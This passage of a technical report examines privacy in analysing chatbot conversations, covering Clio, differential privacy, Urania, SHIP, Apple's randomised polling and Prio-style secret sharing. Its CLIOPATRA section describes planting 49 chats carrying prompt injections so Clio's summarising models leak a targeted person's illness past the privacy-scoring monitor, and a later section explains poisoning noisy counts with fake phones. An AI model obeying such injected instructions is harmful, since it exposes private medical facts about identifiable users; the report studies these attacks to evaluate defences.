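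An outside benchmark gave a similarly clean result, but on weaker evidence. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other recognisable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations and looked for them in the group summaries. When the summaries quoted users directly, 50 of the 52 groups that contained a planted string leaked one. With a minimum group size of 25 and a filter that deleted identifiers, none did, although the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The filter's patterns included the format of the planted strings, so it was almost certain to catch them. The two defences were not tested separately, so the minimum group size may have contributed little.

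Both tests measured how much leaks when everybody uses the system normally. Neither included a user who was trying to make it leak.

### The version for safety staff

Anthropic also runs Clio to look for misuse, without the minimum group size or privacy scoring. Authorised staff can trace the results of these runs to individual accounts. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees get no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio for research, and adds in the last paragraph that it has a different version for safety. Neither version covers accounts with zero data retention.

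This version found things that checks on single conversations had missed. In one group, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that one operation controlled the accounts, and removed them. Another group revealed accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic also used Clio this way after first releasing a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Clio also showed where the company's misuse classifiers went wrong. They flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and they flagged job seekers' requests for help with their CVs because CVs are full of personal information. They often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked to have it translated. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company does not use the results to ban accounts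 automatically.

In the worked case, the developer could use the safety version, but not the research version, to find out whether one person's accounts were behind 200 of the deletions. The safety version allows this only because staff can get back to the accounts and the conversations, so users rely on the same access rules that protect any other stored chat. Neither version is much use for the catastrophic conversation. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for a single example of extreme misuse.

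### The minimum group size and how to get round it

With a minimum group size of m, the system releases nothing about a group of fewer than m conversations. The rule comes from k-anonymity, a standard that Latanya Sweeney described in 2002, under which each person in a released table must look the same as at least k − 1 others. The minimum is meant to prevent an observer who knows that somebody is in the group from telling which conversation is theirs.

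A minimum group size protects a conversation if the observer doesn't know the other conversations in the group. If an attacker wrote a of the n conversations, the real ones are hidden among only n − a. With a minimum of 50, an attacker can plant 49 conversations similar to one real conversation to get the group past the minimum, and anything in the description that is new to the attacker can come only from the real one. The minimum also helps the attacker, because if the real conversation is placed in another group, the system discards the group of 49. The group's appearance is therefore evidence that the victim's conversation is in it.

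Counting accounts as well as conversations makes this attack harder, because the attacker needs up to 49 accounts. This is a Sybil attack, so the rule is only as strong as the check that accounts belong to different people.

A minimum size can also fail to protect a small category without an attacker. Anthropic's appendix gives an example in which 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The system hides the third category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person.

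### Extracting a diagnosis

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) showed that the attack works against a copy of Clio. The researchers tried to learn the illness of one particular person who had discussed it with a chatbot. Kairouz works at Google and is a co-author of Urania.

In the researchers' scenario, the attacker knows the victim's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from social media or a mutual friend. The attacker also has a list of illnesses the victim might have, can experiment with the models that Clio uses, knows or guesses the minimum group size, and can open some accounts. The attacker must also see the group descriptions, either because the developer publishes them or because an employee passes them on. Anthropic has not stated its minimum group size. The researchers assumed 50, partly because the smallest group in one of Anthropic's screenshots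 had 51 members.

The attacker sends 49 chats that resemble what the victim probably wrote and contain instructions to the models inside Clio, a technique called prompt injection. Some instructions are meant to keep the planted text unchanged through the first extraction, and others to make the summarising model include any medical history in the group. The attacker then looks for a published description that fits the victim and learns the illness from it.

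The researchers attacked their copy of Clio, which they ran with four families of models, and not Anthropic's servers or real users. They created 100 patients from a synthetic medical dataset covering 47 diseases, had a model write a realistic chat for each, and mixed these with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. An attacker who never saw Clio's output, and only asked a strong model to guess each patient's illness from their age, gender and symptom, was right for 22% of the patients.

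| Models running Clio | Illness correctly named, guessing where necessary | Attacker answers only when a matching group appears | Share of those answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The highest figure, 65% at nearly perfect precision, was for Qwen, a model Anthropic didn't design Clio's instructions for. With Claude, the attacker got an answer for 17 patients in 100 and was right every time. That is still serious, because the attacker knows which answers to trust. The weakness begins in the first stage, before any attack. Claude's extracts kept the patient's gender in 53% of the chats, the illness in 49% and the age in 22%. This happened because the instructions clearly rule out names but let the model decide whether an age or an illness is identifying.

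The attack gets harder as the number of chats grows, because the victim's chat could fall into more groups. With Claude, and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack produced an answer for 26 of 100 patients when Clio analysed 1,000 chats, for 8 when it analysed 10,000, and for 2 when it analysed 100,000. Both answers at 100,000 chats were again correct. That 2% is a share of people who were individually targeted, not of all users.

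Clio's privacy scoring model flagged none of the 163 groups, across all four model families, from which the researchers had confidently extracted an illness, and it gave more than half of them a perfect 5. A stronger model did no better. The explanations were reasonable in themselves: the text contained no names, age and gender are common facts, and the symptoms were generic. A description of a 47-year-old man with a history of lung cancer fits thousands of people. But the attacker already knows which man it is and wants only the diagnosis, and the scoring model cannot take into account what a particular reader already knows.

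In a second version, the attack made the description look like an ordinary request for help with a research paper that happened to mention the disease, so that a human reviewer would have no reason to stop it. With Claude, this version succeeded about as often as the first. The researchers also tried to extract secret access keys from 100 coding chats and got 56, but these chats were unusually easy targets because each one asked for the key to appear exactly as written.

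OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use similar methods. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use sorts chats into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. An attacker has no free text to manipulate, but could still pad a category with planted chats. Annamalai and colleagues think that Microsoft's and Google's systems are also open to attack in principle, but they have not tried attacking any of the three companies' systems.

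### The pilot and its audit

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to let outsiders use the tool, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each from April and May. The conversations came from individual subscribers and free users, so the sample would have excluded a hospital's business account. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and the researchers received group descriptions and counts but no conversations. The Stanford group found that people handed Claude tasks with real consequences in more than half of the conversations, which it had not expected from earlier research.

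The arrangement made mistakes hard to find because nobody could compare a description with the chats behind it. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there gave misleading categories for Claude's users. Anthropic withheld all results for one Oxford question because it suspected that bad wording had distorted them. Its staff also read every group description before release and changed or removed under 5% in each study, mostly ones that described how users had got round Claude's safeguards.

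Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit before publishing the results. It gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the group descriptions, a written threat model, $1,000 of Claude credits and two weeks to identify somebody. The threat model assumes a competent and motivated intruder with access to the best AI models and everything a member of the public could find. It lists four harms: linking a named person to a conversation, learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, learning one about a small group, and exposing an organisation's private plans. One of its examples is inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition, so Anthropic would count CLIOPATRA's result as a breach.

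The lab did not identify anyone or find any violation of the threat model. It did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept phrases specific to that software. Anthropic did not consider this a breach, because many unrelated people use the project. The company still plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, change how the model writes descriptions, and run the lab's linking method on future releases.

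### Could somebody do this to the real system?

In its threat model, Anthropic considers planted conversations and judges the attack "possible, but so difficult" that the reward would not justify it. The company publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, fall into one group that meets the minimum size, and pass automated and human review.

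The last of these is the least convincing, because the automated review passed all 163 leaking groups and the disguised version of the attack targets human reviewers. Keeping the study's question secret is a better defence. CLIOPATRA's planted chats work on the standard question of what the user asked for, and a study about frustration or delegation would group the chats differently. Keeping the dates secret only makes the attack harder, since a patient attacker can keep planting chats.

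Sampling is the strongest defence. Suppose a study takes one conversation in 100. The attacker can make up for the planted chats that the sample misses by sending about 100 times as many, or roughly 5,000, but cannot change the one-in-100 chance that the victim's own chat is sampled. If the attack then works on two victims in 100, as it did with Claude at 100,000 chats, the overall chance of success is about one in 5,000. Annamalai and colleagues point out that when the sample does include the victim's chat and enough planted ones, the attacker gets the answer and knows it is right. Whether this is likely enough to worry about depends on the sampling rate, which Anthropic does not publish.

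The protection disappears if the developer stops sampling. To count deletions properly, the developer would have to run the tool on most of the week's conversations, which would almost certainly include the victim's chat.

*Research highlight*, a March blog post by the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, who writes as Ted, also allows that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice. He reasoned that Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly, probably had reasonable security and data governance, and analysed only a sample. But he criticised the Clio paper for presenting the design as private in itself and for overlooking planted data, although researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to active attacks. His first reason no longer applies to the pilot, because Anthropic published the pilot's group descriptions in August.

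Passing one audit does not prove that a system is private. Annamalai and colleagues argue that, for systems of this kind in general, privacy has to hold for every person in the data, including the unusual ones. They add that a system that combines sampling, grouping and suppression can look safe until someone finds the right attack, as has happened repeatedly with databases. The audit also didn't test their attack, because the Imperial lab received finished descriptions months after Anthropic had drawn the sample and so could not have planted chats. Its result is good evidence that a reader of the published data cannot identify people, but it doesn't cover a reader who also wrote some of the chats. Anthropic could test that case by letting testers plant chats during a future study, with their own accounts as the targets.

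Raising the minimum will not close the gap by itself. With a minimum of 1,000, an attacker would need 999 planted chats, and perhaps as many accounts. The operation that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had more than 3,500 accounts. The higher minimum would also remove the 300 deletions from the developer's results, even if the developer ran the tool on every conversation.

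## Differential privacy and the rare event

A minimum group size fails when an attacker writes most of the records in the group. Differential privacy (DP), which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, still works then, because it limits how much any single record can change the published result, whatever the other records contain and whoever wrote them. A program can meet this limit only by adding randomness to what it publishes. In the worked case, the randomness barely affects the developer's count of the 300 deletions, but it makes the one catastrophic conversation practically impossible to notice.

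### The definition

Let M be a program that reads a set of records and publishes a result, with some randomness in it. Let x and x′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. In the form that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

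Suppose the hospital clerk is deciding whether to let her conversation into the week's statistics. If she takes part, the probability of any harm she fears from their publication, such as a colleague guessing that she made a complaint, is at most e^ε times what it would otherwise be, plus δ. The factor e^ε is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the data include a conversation of hers about an illness, the published result can raise that to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 99.6% at ε = 10.

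δ allows for a small chance that the first limit fails. δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a program that picked one of a million conversations at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001.

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts that also apply to the clerk. If the statistics show that night staff often ask about insomnia, a reader may guess that she does too, but the reader would have guessed the same if her conversation had been left out of the data. The inequality holds even when an attacker has written 999,999 of the million conversations, so planted chats don't break it.

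### Counting the deletions

The most accurate method is to add noise once, to the total. A program counts the 300 deletions and adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit away from zero. Removing one conversation changes the count by at most one, so it makes any published figure at most e^ε times more or less likely. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε. At ε = 1, this is about 1.4, and the published figure lies within 3 of the original count 95% of the time. The noise is the same for ten thousand users as for a billion, and it is small compared with the 1,000 or so false reports that the model judging the conversations could add.

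But whoever adds the noise must first see the true answers. If the developer adds it, a thief or a court can still get those answers. Google runs a system that adds the noise inside protected hardware.

With randomised response, nobody needs to see the true answers, because each phone adds noise to its own. Asked whether an agent deleted files without permission, the phone tells the truth with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1 it tells the truth 73.1% of the time and lies 26.9% of the time. If Y of the n phones say yes, the developer estimates the true number as

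(Y − (1 − p)n) / (2p − 1)

With no deletions, about 268,940 of the million phones would report yes. With 300 deletions, about 269,080 would, a difference of about 140, but chance moves the number by about 440 in a typical week. The corrected estimate would average 300 with a standard deviation of about 960, so the developer can't tell whether there were any deletions. The noise grows only with the square root of the number of phones, so a large enough service could still estimate the number of deletions, but it would need about a billion phones to get within 10% at the same deletion rate.

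Shuffling is a compromise between the two. Each phone encrypts its answer with the developer's public key and sends it to a separate party, the shuffler, which removes the senders' addresses, mixes the million answers and passes them on. Since the developer can no longer connect an answer to a phone, each phone needs to add much less noise. Suppose each phone has a 1 in 5,000 chance of answering with a coin flip instead of the truth. About 200 phones will flip a coin, and about 100 of them will send a false yes. The developer receives about 400 yeses, subtracts the expected 100, and gets an estimate of 300 with a standard deviation of about 10. This satisfies ε = 1 with δ below one in a billion, because nobody knows exactly how many of the yeses are false.

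| Where the noise enters | Standard deviation of the count at ε = 1 | Whom the clerk has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the total | 1.4 | Whoever adds up the true answers |
| On each phone, before shuffling | 10 | The shuffler, not to share its records with the developer |
| On each phone, without shuffling | 960 | Her own phone |

If the shuffler and the developer pool their records, they can match each yes to a phone, and three in four of those answers will be true. Privacy also depends on other people's phones. If an attacker ran 900,000 of the million phones, only about ten false yeses from honest phones would hide the clerk's yes.

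### Why one event cannot reliably set off an alarm

The catastrophic conversation is a single record, so the definition applies to it directly. Let x be the week's conversations including the catastrophic one, let x′ be the same week without it, and let E be the event that an alarm sounds. Then

chance of an alarm when it happened ≤ e^ε × chance of a false alarm + δ

If the developer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, or about one every two years, then at ε = 1 the alarm can catch the catastrophic conversation at most 2.7% of the time. This limit applies to every differentially private program, even one with a perfect classifier. Catching the conversation 90% of the time requires e^ε to be at least 90, so ε must be at least 4.5. The ordinary noisy count needs an ε of about 5.5.

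The developer can still detect events that happen several times. At ε = 1, an alarm that sounds when the noisy count exceeds 3.9 has a 1% false-alarm rate. It would catch one catastrophic conversation 2.7% of the time, but six in the same week about 94% of the time. DP can therefore reveal a campaign, but it rules out reliable alerts about single incidents by design, because its definition forbids any output that reliably reveals one person's conversation.

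### Would a larger ε or another unit help?

A developer can choose an ε larger than 1, and many systems do. The table shows how a larger ε helps the developer and how it could also help somebody looking for the clerk.

| ε | Best possible detection, with 1% false alarms | Highest a reader's 1% suspicion about one person can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% |
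| 4.5 | 90% | 48% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% |

The last column is a worst case that does not apply to everyone. If the program publishes only whether a conversation about biological weapons took place, a patient's chat about her illness does not affect the result, even at ε = 6. That protection comes from the narrow question, and DP adds little to it. The people who need the guarantee are those whose work the classifier confuses with weapons development, such as vaccine researchers, and a large ε offers them little protection.

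Even with a larger ε, the alarm only shows that one of a million conversations was dangerous, not which one. To close the right account, the developer needs a separate verdict on each conversation. If it accepts one false positive per week, or one in a million conversations, 90% detection requires an ε of at least 13.7, which corresponds to a permitted factor of 900,000.

Changing the privacy unit, or what counts as one "record", creates other problems. Suppose the developer protects single messages at ε = 1. A conversation with five dangerous messages could then count five times, which raises the limit for the whole conversation to ε = 5, enough for 90% detection. However, a patient who writes five messages about her illness also gets this weaker protection, and an attacker who needs only one message would still be hard to detect. A larger unit makes detection harder. If the unit were a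 whole hospital, and all 300 deletions happened in one hospital, the 2.7% limit on detection would apply to all 300 together.

The developer could instead apply DP only to conversations that its misuse classifier does not flag, and let staff read the flagged ones. Staff would then get alerts about individual conversations, but the privacy guarantee would not cover those conversations, and anyone wrongly flagged would lose the protection without knowing it.

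### One conversation, one person, and a year of releases

In the worked case each user has one conversation, so protecting a conversation also protects the user, but in practice people return. If the clerk has 20 conversations about the same illness in a week, a guarantee of ε = 1 per conversation becomes ε = 20 for her, and e^20 is about 485 million. The developer can truthfully advertise ε = 1 even though she has almost no formal protection.

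To protect each user, the developer can cap the number of conversations a user contributes. With a cap of 20, the noise has to be 20 times larger, and the count of deletions has a standard deviation of about 28, which is still small enough to detect 300 deletions. But the program can only apply the cap to conversations it can link to the same person. It treats someone with three accounts as three users, and the cap doesn't cover a patient whom ten nurses mention in their own conversations.

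A cap also affects the developer's third question, whether the same person is behind several deletions. If one account produced 200 of the 300 deletions and the rest came from separate accounts, a cap of one per account would reduce the count to about 101. By comparing the capped and uncapped counts, the developer could infer that the deletions were concentrated without learning which account was responsible. This comparison would not help if the person had used 200 accounts.

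Repeating an analysis also weakens the guarantee, because the noise averages out. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) gives the basic composition rule, that two ε-private analyses of the same data are together 2ε-private. If the developer published the count for the same week 52 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the figures and reduce the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.2, which is enough to tell 300 from 299.

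With a new count each week, each conversation enters only one count, so the limit per conversation stays at ε = 1. But a person who uses the service every week enters all 52, so her yearly total is 52. To keep that total at 1, the developer has to divide this "privacy budget" among the weeks, which raises the standard deviation of each weekly count to about 74, or about 44 with a different kind of noise and tighter accounting. Dividing the budget weakens an alarm more than a count. Even a generous yearly budget of 4.5 leaves 0.087 per week, and an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate could then detect a catastrophic conversation at most 1.09% of the time. Every additional question about the same people uses the same budget.

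### Urania

Counting deletions is easy because the developer knows in advance what to count. Clio is meant to discover things nobody thought to ask about, and Google's Urania attempts the same under differential privacy, in four steps.

1. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation, here in up to 20 words, and another program turns the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A DP version of k-means outputs only noisy group centres, since a list of which conversation belongs to which group would expose individuals.
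3. The program counts the conversations nearest each centre, adds noise, and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. For a sample from each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. A model writes a title and description for the group from these keywords alone.

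An empty group can pass the size check by chance and get random keywords. This matters because in the attack on Clio, the appearance of a group was itself evidence about the victim. A planted chat can still carry instructions to the model that picks keywords, but it can change at most five words from a list that the attacker does not control. DP limits leaks by prompt injection to a degree that depends on ε, so Knop and Liu overstate the guarantee when they write that it makes such leaks impossible.

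Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio that adds no noise. They divided the privacy budget ε among the centres, the keyword counts, the group sizes and the keyword list, and the first column below gives the total.

| Total ε | Share of the comparison's topics that Urania covered | Number of groups | Comparisons in which a model judge preferred Urania |
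|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.723 | about 3,700 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.461 | about 3,300 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.271 | not given | 69% |
| 5 | 0.078 | about 300 | 64% |

The strictest setting still has a fairly large ε, yet the system misses more than nine topics in ten there. From the first row to the second, the number of groups falls by 11% but topic coverage falls by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering drops certain kinds of conversation, but couldn't determine which. Rare agent failures are a likely candidate, since small topics have the least chance of getting their own cluster centre.

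The judge's preference for the private summaries is weak evidence of quality. When a model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5 for how well it described the original conversation, both kinds averaged below 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio titled the group "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania called it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The judge may have favored broad, confident titles. Liu and colleagues suggest that human readers would be better at noticing the lost detail.

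Urania's privacy test is also weak. The researchers built sets of 100 invented conversations, put one sensitive health conversation in half of the sets, and tried to tell from the summaries which sets contained it. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.58 against the version without noise. Because the attack barely worked on either version, the difference is poor evidence of how well Urania resists a determined attacker. The test also ran at ε = 21, where the formal guarantee allows one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of more than a billion. The proof is a better argument for Urania, provided ε is small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

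The proof covers a single conversation, not a single user, although Knop and Liu describe ε as limiting the influence of "any single user's contributions". Liu and colleagues leave open how to protect whole users and how to handle data that keeps arriving. Google has continued this work, and in a June conference talk, *A DP Framework for Gaining Insights into AI Chatbot Use*, Pravilov (2026) discussed the operational challenges of using Urania.

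### SHIP

Much of Urania's loss comes from compressing each group into a few keywords. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a system published in October, has analysts write down their questions first, then releases a table of invented records that can be used to answer them. A model uses the questions to choose the table's attributes, such as the user's intent and the topic. For each attribute, the system builds categories on three levels, such as mathematics, then calculus, then differential calculus. It takes some categories from the conversations, keeping only those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. Another model fills the gaps from general knowledge, without reading any conversations.

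The program then takes noisy measurements of how often categories occur together and generates a table with roughly the same statistics. Because further processing of a published DP result uses no more of the privacy budget, analysts can query this table as often as they like.

Chen and colleagues had a model answer 300 factual questions about WildChat from each system's output alone. At ε = 1, it answered 63.0% correctly from SHIP's table, 6.0% from Urania's summaries, and 45.3% from the output of the strongest alternative, a simpler system with one level of categories. Averaged over ε = 1, 5 and 10, SHIP beat the strongest alternative by 12.7 percentage points. On open-ended questions, its lead was 9.0 points in F1, a score that combines the share of an answer's claims that are correct with the share of true findings the answer includes.

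The comparison favours SHIP, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The test measures how well a system answers prepared questions, which SHIP was designed to do and Urania was not. A model also produced the correct answers for WildChat using three levels of categories, like SHIP's. Accuracy fell to 53.3% at ε = 5 and rose to 58.7% at ε = 10. If privacy noise were the main source of error, accuracy should have improved steadily with ε, so the models' mistakes and chance variation in a single run probably matter as much.

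For rare events, SHIP has the same limits as every other DP system. Chen and colleagues set aside questions about individual records as "inherently less compatible with privacy". They also analysed only a random 2% of WildChat's 838,000 chats, partly to save money. Sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee, so they could use an ε of about 4.5 on the sample and still have ε = 1 for the whole collection. An alarm could then catch the catastrophic conversation nine times in ten if it were in the sample, but 98 samples in 100 would miss it, so the overall chance is again 2.7%. About six of the 300 deletions would be in the sample. By its formula, SHIP needs roughly 30 sampled conversations in a category to discover it from the data at ε = 1.

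SHIP also did badly when Chen and colleagues asked for the order in which conversations moved between topics. Even at ε = 10, the table contained too many short sequences and failed to recover the long ones. This would be a problem when investigating AI agents, because an investigator can understand the loss of the 48,218 files only as a sequence of steps.

### Apple's phones

Apple has the best-known deployment of randomised answers for AI features. In April 2025, according to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025), the company described how it learns how people use its AI without collecting what they write. For Genmoji, which draws an emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat", Apple asks a random selection of phones whether they have seen a particular fragment of text. A phone may return the true answer, a different fragment chosen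 at random, or no match. The answers carry no IP address or account ID, and Apple sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it. Only people who have agreed to share device analytics take part.

Longer texts need another method, because two people rarely write the same email. Apple has a model write many artificial emails on different topics and sends numerical representations of them to some phones. Each phone compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise, which artificial email is closest. The real emails stay on the phone. Apple learns which artificial emails phones report most often, and can generate more like them to test or train its models. Apple also planned to use DP for its writing tools, image generators and visual search.

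Apple does not give an ε in this account, and its Apple Intelligence privacy terms of September 2026 mention only "privacy-preserving techniques". The figure of "hundreds of people" suggests that ε is fairly large. If a million phones answered a yes-or-no question without shuffling, ε would have to be about 4.6 for 300 users to stand out by three standard deviations. Apple may need a smaller ε because it polls fewer phones or because removing the addresses gives it some of the benefit of shuffling, but outsiders cannot check this.

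For some purposes, Apple now collects people's actual words. When iOS 27 came out on 14 September 2026, phones began asking people who turn on the new Siri whether to share audio and text to improve Siri and Apple's foundation models. *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that Apple had previously asked only about improving Siri and Dictation. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Miller's point that the type of data is the same as before but its use in training those models is new. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, the company may store and review what participants say to Siri, and their conversation history if they use the Siri app. It stores this under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, so reports from different hours are hard to link, though their content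 can still identify the speaker. Apple has not said that DP failed to meet its needs, but it cannot learn from noisy polls why one request went wrong.

### Fake phones

Randomised answers are easy to manipulate. A fake phone in the worked case can skip the coin flips and always answer yes. The developer's formula subtracts the yeses expected from noise and scales up the rest, so at ε = 1 each fake yes adds 1.58 deletions to the estimate, and 3,000 fake phones add about 4,700. At ε = 0.1, each fake phone adds 10.5. An attacker can also hide real deletions. At ε = 1, about 515 phones that always answer no would, on average, cancel all 300. No single answer exposes the attacker, because honest phones with no deletion to report also answer yes 27% of the time.

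The effect grows when phones choose from a long list. Suppose that at ε = 1 each phone names one of 1,000 words, and names its true word e times as often as any other. An honest phone then names its true word only about 0.27% of the time, so the formula has to scale up the reports to compensate. As a result, a fake phone that always names the same word counts as about 580 people. With a million phones, a hundred fakes would make an unused word look as if 58,000 people had typed it, which is more than three standard deviations of the noise. Apple's protocol differs and its settings are not public, so these figures do not apply directly to Genmoji.

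One partial defence, *LDPRecover*, estimates what the fake answers would look like as a group and solves for the real frequencies that best fit the rest. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) describes it as significantly effective against a standard attack on three common protocols. It does better if the developer has past data, because a word that suddenly becomes popular is suspicious. New attacks keep appearing, including one in November 2026 on protocols for studying social networks (*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026)). Such corrections rely on patterns across many answers, so they offer little help with a count as small as 300. For a count that small, the developer would have to keep the fake phones out, which requires somebody to check that each phone is real without learning whose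 it is.

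## Splitting each report between servers

Unlike randomised answers, secret sharing protects a phone's owner without making any answers false. The phone splits its answer into two numbers that look random on their own and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. The developer gets an exact count of the 300 deletions, and nobody sees an individual answer unless the two organisations combine the numbers they received.

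### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

Additive secret sharing works with remainders. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 97 counts as 0 and 98 as 1. Suppose three phones each report whether an agent deleted files without permission, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each phone sends server A a random number from 0 to 96, and sends server B the number that makes the two add up to its answer modulo 97.

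| Phone | Answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 40 | 58 |
| Second | 0 | 70 | 27 |
| Third | 1 | 15 | 83 |
| Total modulo 97 | 2 | 28 | 71 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The two totals, 28 and 71, add up to 99, which is 2 modulo 97, the correct number of deletions. Server A receives 40 from the first phone, but 40 fits a yes (with 58) and a no (with 57) equally well. More computing power would not help server A, because it lacks the number sent to the other server. A phone can also split its answer among five servers, and any four of the five numbers together would reveal nothing about the answer.

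The modulus has to be larger than the largest possible total. With a modulus of 97, the 300 deletions would come out as 9. The prime number 1,000,003 is large enough for a million phones.

The total is exact, so differential privacy's limit on alarms does not apply. If the phones could recognise a catastrophic conversation, a single one would raise the weekly count from 0 to 1, and the developer would know that it had happened, though not on which phone. But an exact total can reveal one person's answer to anyone who knows all the others. To guard against this, each server can add its own noise to its total. At ε = 1, the count of deletions would then have a standard deviation of about 2, compared with 960 when each phone adds noise, but the limit on alarms would apply again.

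### How the servers reject a claim of 1,000

A dishonest phone could send shares of 400,000 and 601,003, which add up to 1,000 modulo 1,000,003. Each share looks random on its own, so one phone could add 1,000 deletions to the total. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) solved this by having the phone attach a proof that its answer is valid, which the servers check without seeing the answer.

An answer x is a valid yes or no exactly when x(x − 1) = 0. For a claim of 1,000 the product is 999,000. The servers can add shares without talking to each other, but they can't multiply them that way, because the product mixes server A's numbers with server B's. In Prio, the phone does the multiplication and the servers check its work:

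1. The phone chooses two straight lines, f and g, with random values at point 0. At point 1, f equals x and g equals x − 1. The phone multiplies them to get a curve, h = f × g, so h(1) = x(x − 1).
2. It sends each server a share of x, of the two random starting values and of the numbers that describe h.
3. Each server works out its own shares of f and g, which takes only additions and multiplications by known constants.
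4. The servers pick a random point r that the phone could not have predicted, and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r). For this single multiplication they use one-time random numbers, which the phone also supplies in shares.
5. They combine their shares of h(1) and accept the report only if the result is 0.

If the phone claims 1,000 and sends the correct h, step 5 gives 999,000 and the servers reject the report. If it instead sends a false curve that passes through 0 at point 1, that curve differs from f × g and can match it at only a few points. With this modulus, the random check then misses the fraud at most about three times in a million, even if the phone also falsifies the one-time numbers. Real systems use much larger moduli, which make the chance of a miss negligible.

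Numbers larger than 1 need a few more checks. If the developer asks how many times an agent deleted something and allows up to 15, the phone sends the number and its four binary digits. The servers check that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the number. Four binary digits cannot represent more than 15, so the servers reject a claim of 1,000. The proofs also take little computing time. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh measured 26 milliseconds of work for the sender and, on average, less than 2 milliseconds for the servers.

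The proof shows only that an answer is allowed, so a fake phone can still falsely claim one deletion. 3,000 fake phones would add 3,000 to the count, compared with about 4,700 under randomised yes-or-no answers at ε = 1.

*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies Prio3, a faster successor that uses the same approach. One version produces a histogram. Each phone puts a 1 in one of several boxes and a 0 in the rest, and the servers check that exactly one box contains a 1. If the boxes were "no deletions", "one", "two to ten" and "more than ten", the developer could see that a single phone accounted for a large share of the 300, but not which phone it was.

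### The Distributed Aggregation Protocol

The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) sets the message formats for two organisations running Prio3 together and the rules for when they can release a total. The phone encrypts one share for each server and uploads both to one of them, the Leader, which forwards the other server's share without being able to read it. The two servers check each report's proof and add up the valid reports. They count each report at most once and release a total only when the batch has reached the minimum size set by whoever runs the measurement.

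DAP is not yet a finished standard. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) was published as draft 20 on 21 October. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has reached consensus but must write up the result before submitting the protocol for approval. The original target for submission was December 2023. Prio3, specified in the IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), is closer to publication. That document's history shows that the steering group of the IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, opened its final poll on 18 October. Three members had voted by the end of the month, and none objected.

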